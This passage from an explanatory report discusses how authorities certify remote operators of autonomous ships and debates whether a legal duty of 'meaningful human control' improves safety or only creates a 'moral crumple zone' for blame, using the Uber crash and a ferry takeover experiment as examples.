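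Some national authorities have started to work out how to train and certify remote operators. In June 2025, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA, 2025) published a pilot framework. The MCA's *RO Certification Framework* describes a route to a general certificate of proficiency.

### The dispute over meaningful human control

Under the Code, every autonomous ship has a human master, on board or ashore, who is responsible for it at all times. Supporters of this approach speak of "meaningful human control", which requires more than naming someone as responsible. In Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the Norwegian safety researcher Gunhild Sætren says it takes real authority, situation awareness, time and a genuine ability to intervene.

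The best argument for requiring a human backup is that designers cannot foresee every situation. A person may recognise a diver's flag or a burning boat that the software has no category for, and can work out a response that nobody programmed. Ocean Autonomy gives the example of US Airways Flight 1549, whose pilots landed on the Hudson River within minutes of losing both engines to a bird strike in 2009. Their success also depended on decades of work on cockpit design, teamwork and simulator training. Supporters can argue that a legal duty to keep people in control gives shipping companies more reason to pay for similar preparation, build good displays and allow time for a takeover.

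Critics answer that a company can meet the duty cheaply by putting someone in front of a screen. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". The operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure and so protect the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, adds that requiring human oversight can make flawed software seem acceptable, because people assume the overseer will catch its mistakes.

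A road accident in Arizona in 2018 illustrates the critics' fear. An automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention, but found that Uber's weak supervision and its failure to deal with complacency had contributed. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver could have watched the road and had a chance to act, but Uber had created a job that people are known to do badly.

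The two sides are closer than they seem, because Ocean Autonomy also calls an override symbolic if the operator lacks the means to use it well. They differ more over what should happen when nobody can provide those means. Every session in the Norwegian ferry experiment had a human backup. A rule requiring one would have improved safety in the sessions where operators had 60 seconds to take over. In the sessions with three ferries, 20 seconds and no warning, nobody took over in time, so the rule would have given people someone to blame without making the ferries safer.

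A better rule would make the company prove that its operators can take over in time, by testing ordinary staff late in a shift with failures they do not expect. If they cannot, the ship would have to reach a fallback state without them, and the company would be responsible for the outcome. IMO has taken a step toward this by asking that operators have "ample time and sufficient information", but it has set no test for either, and the master stays responsible even when both are missing. The Code's record-keeping rules may help such a master. Under these rules, ships should log enough to reconstruct what happened, including the software's decisions, and keep the data for at least 30 days. An investigator could use the log to establish how long the operator had to act.
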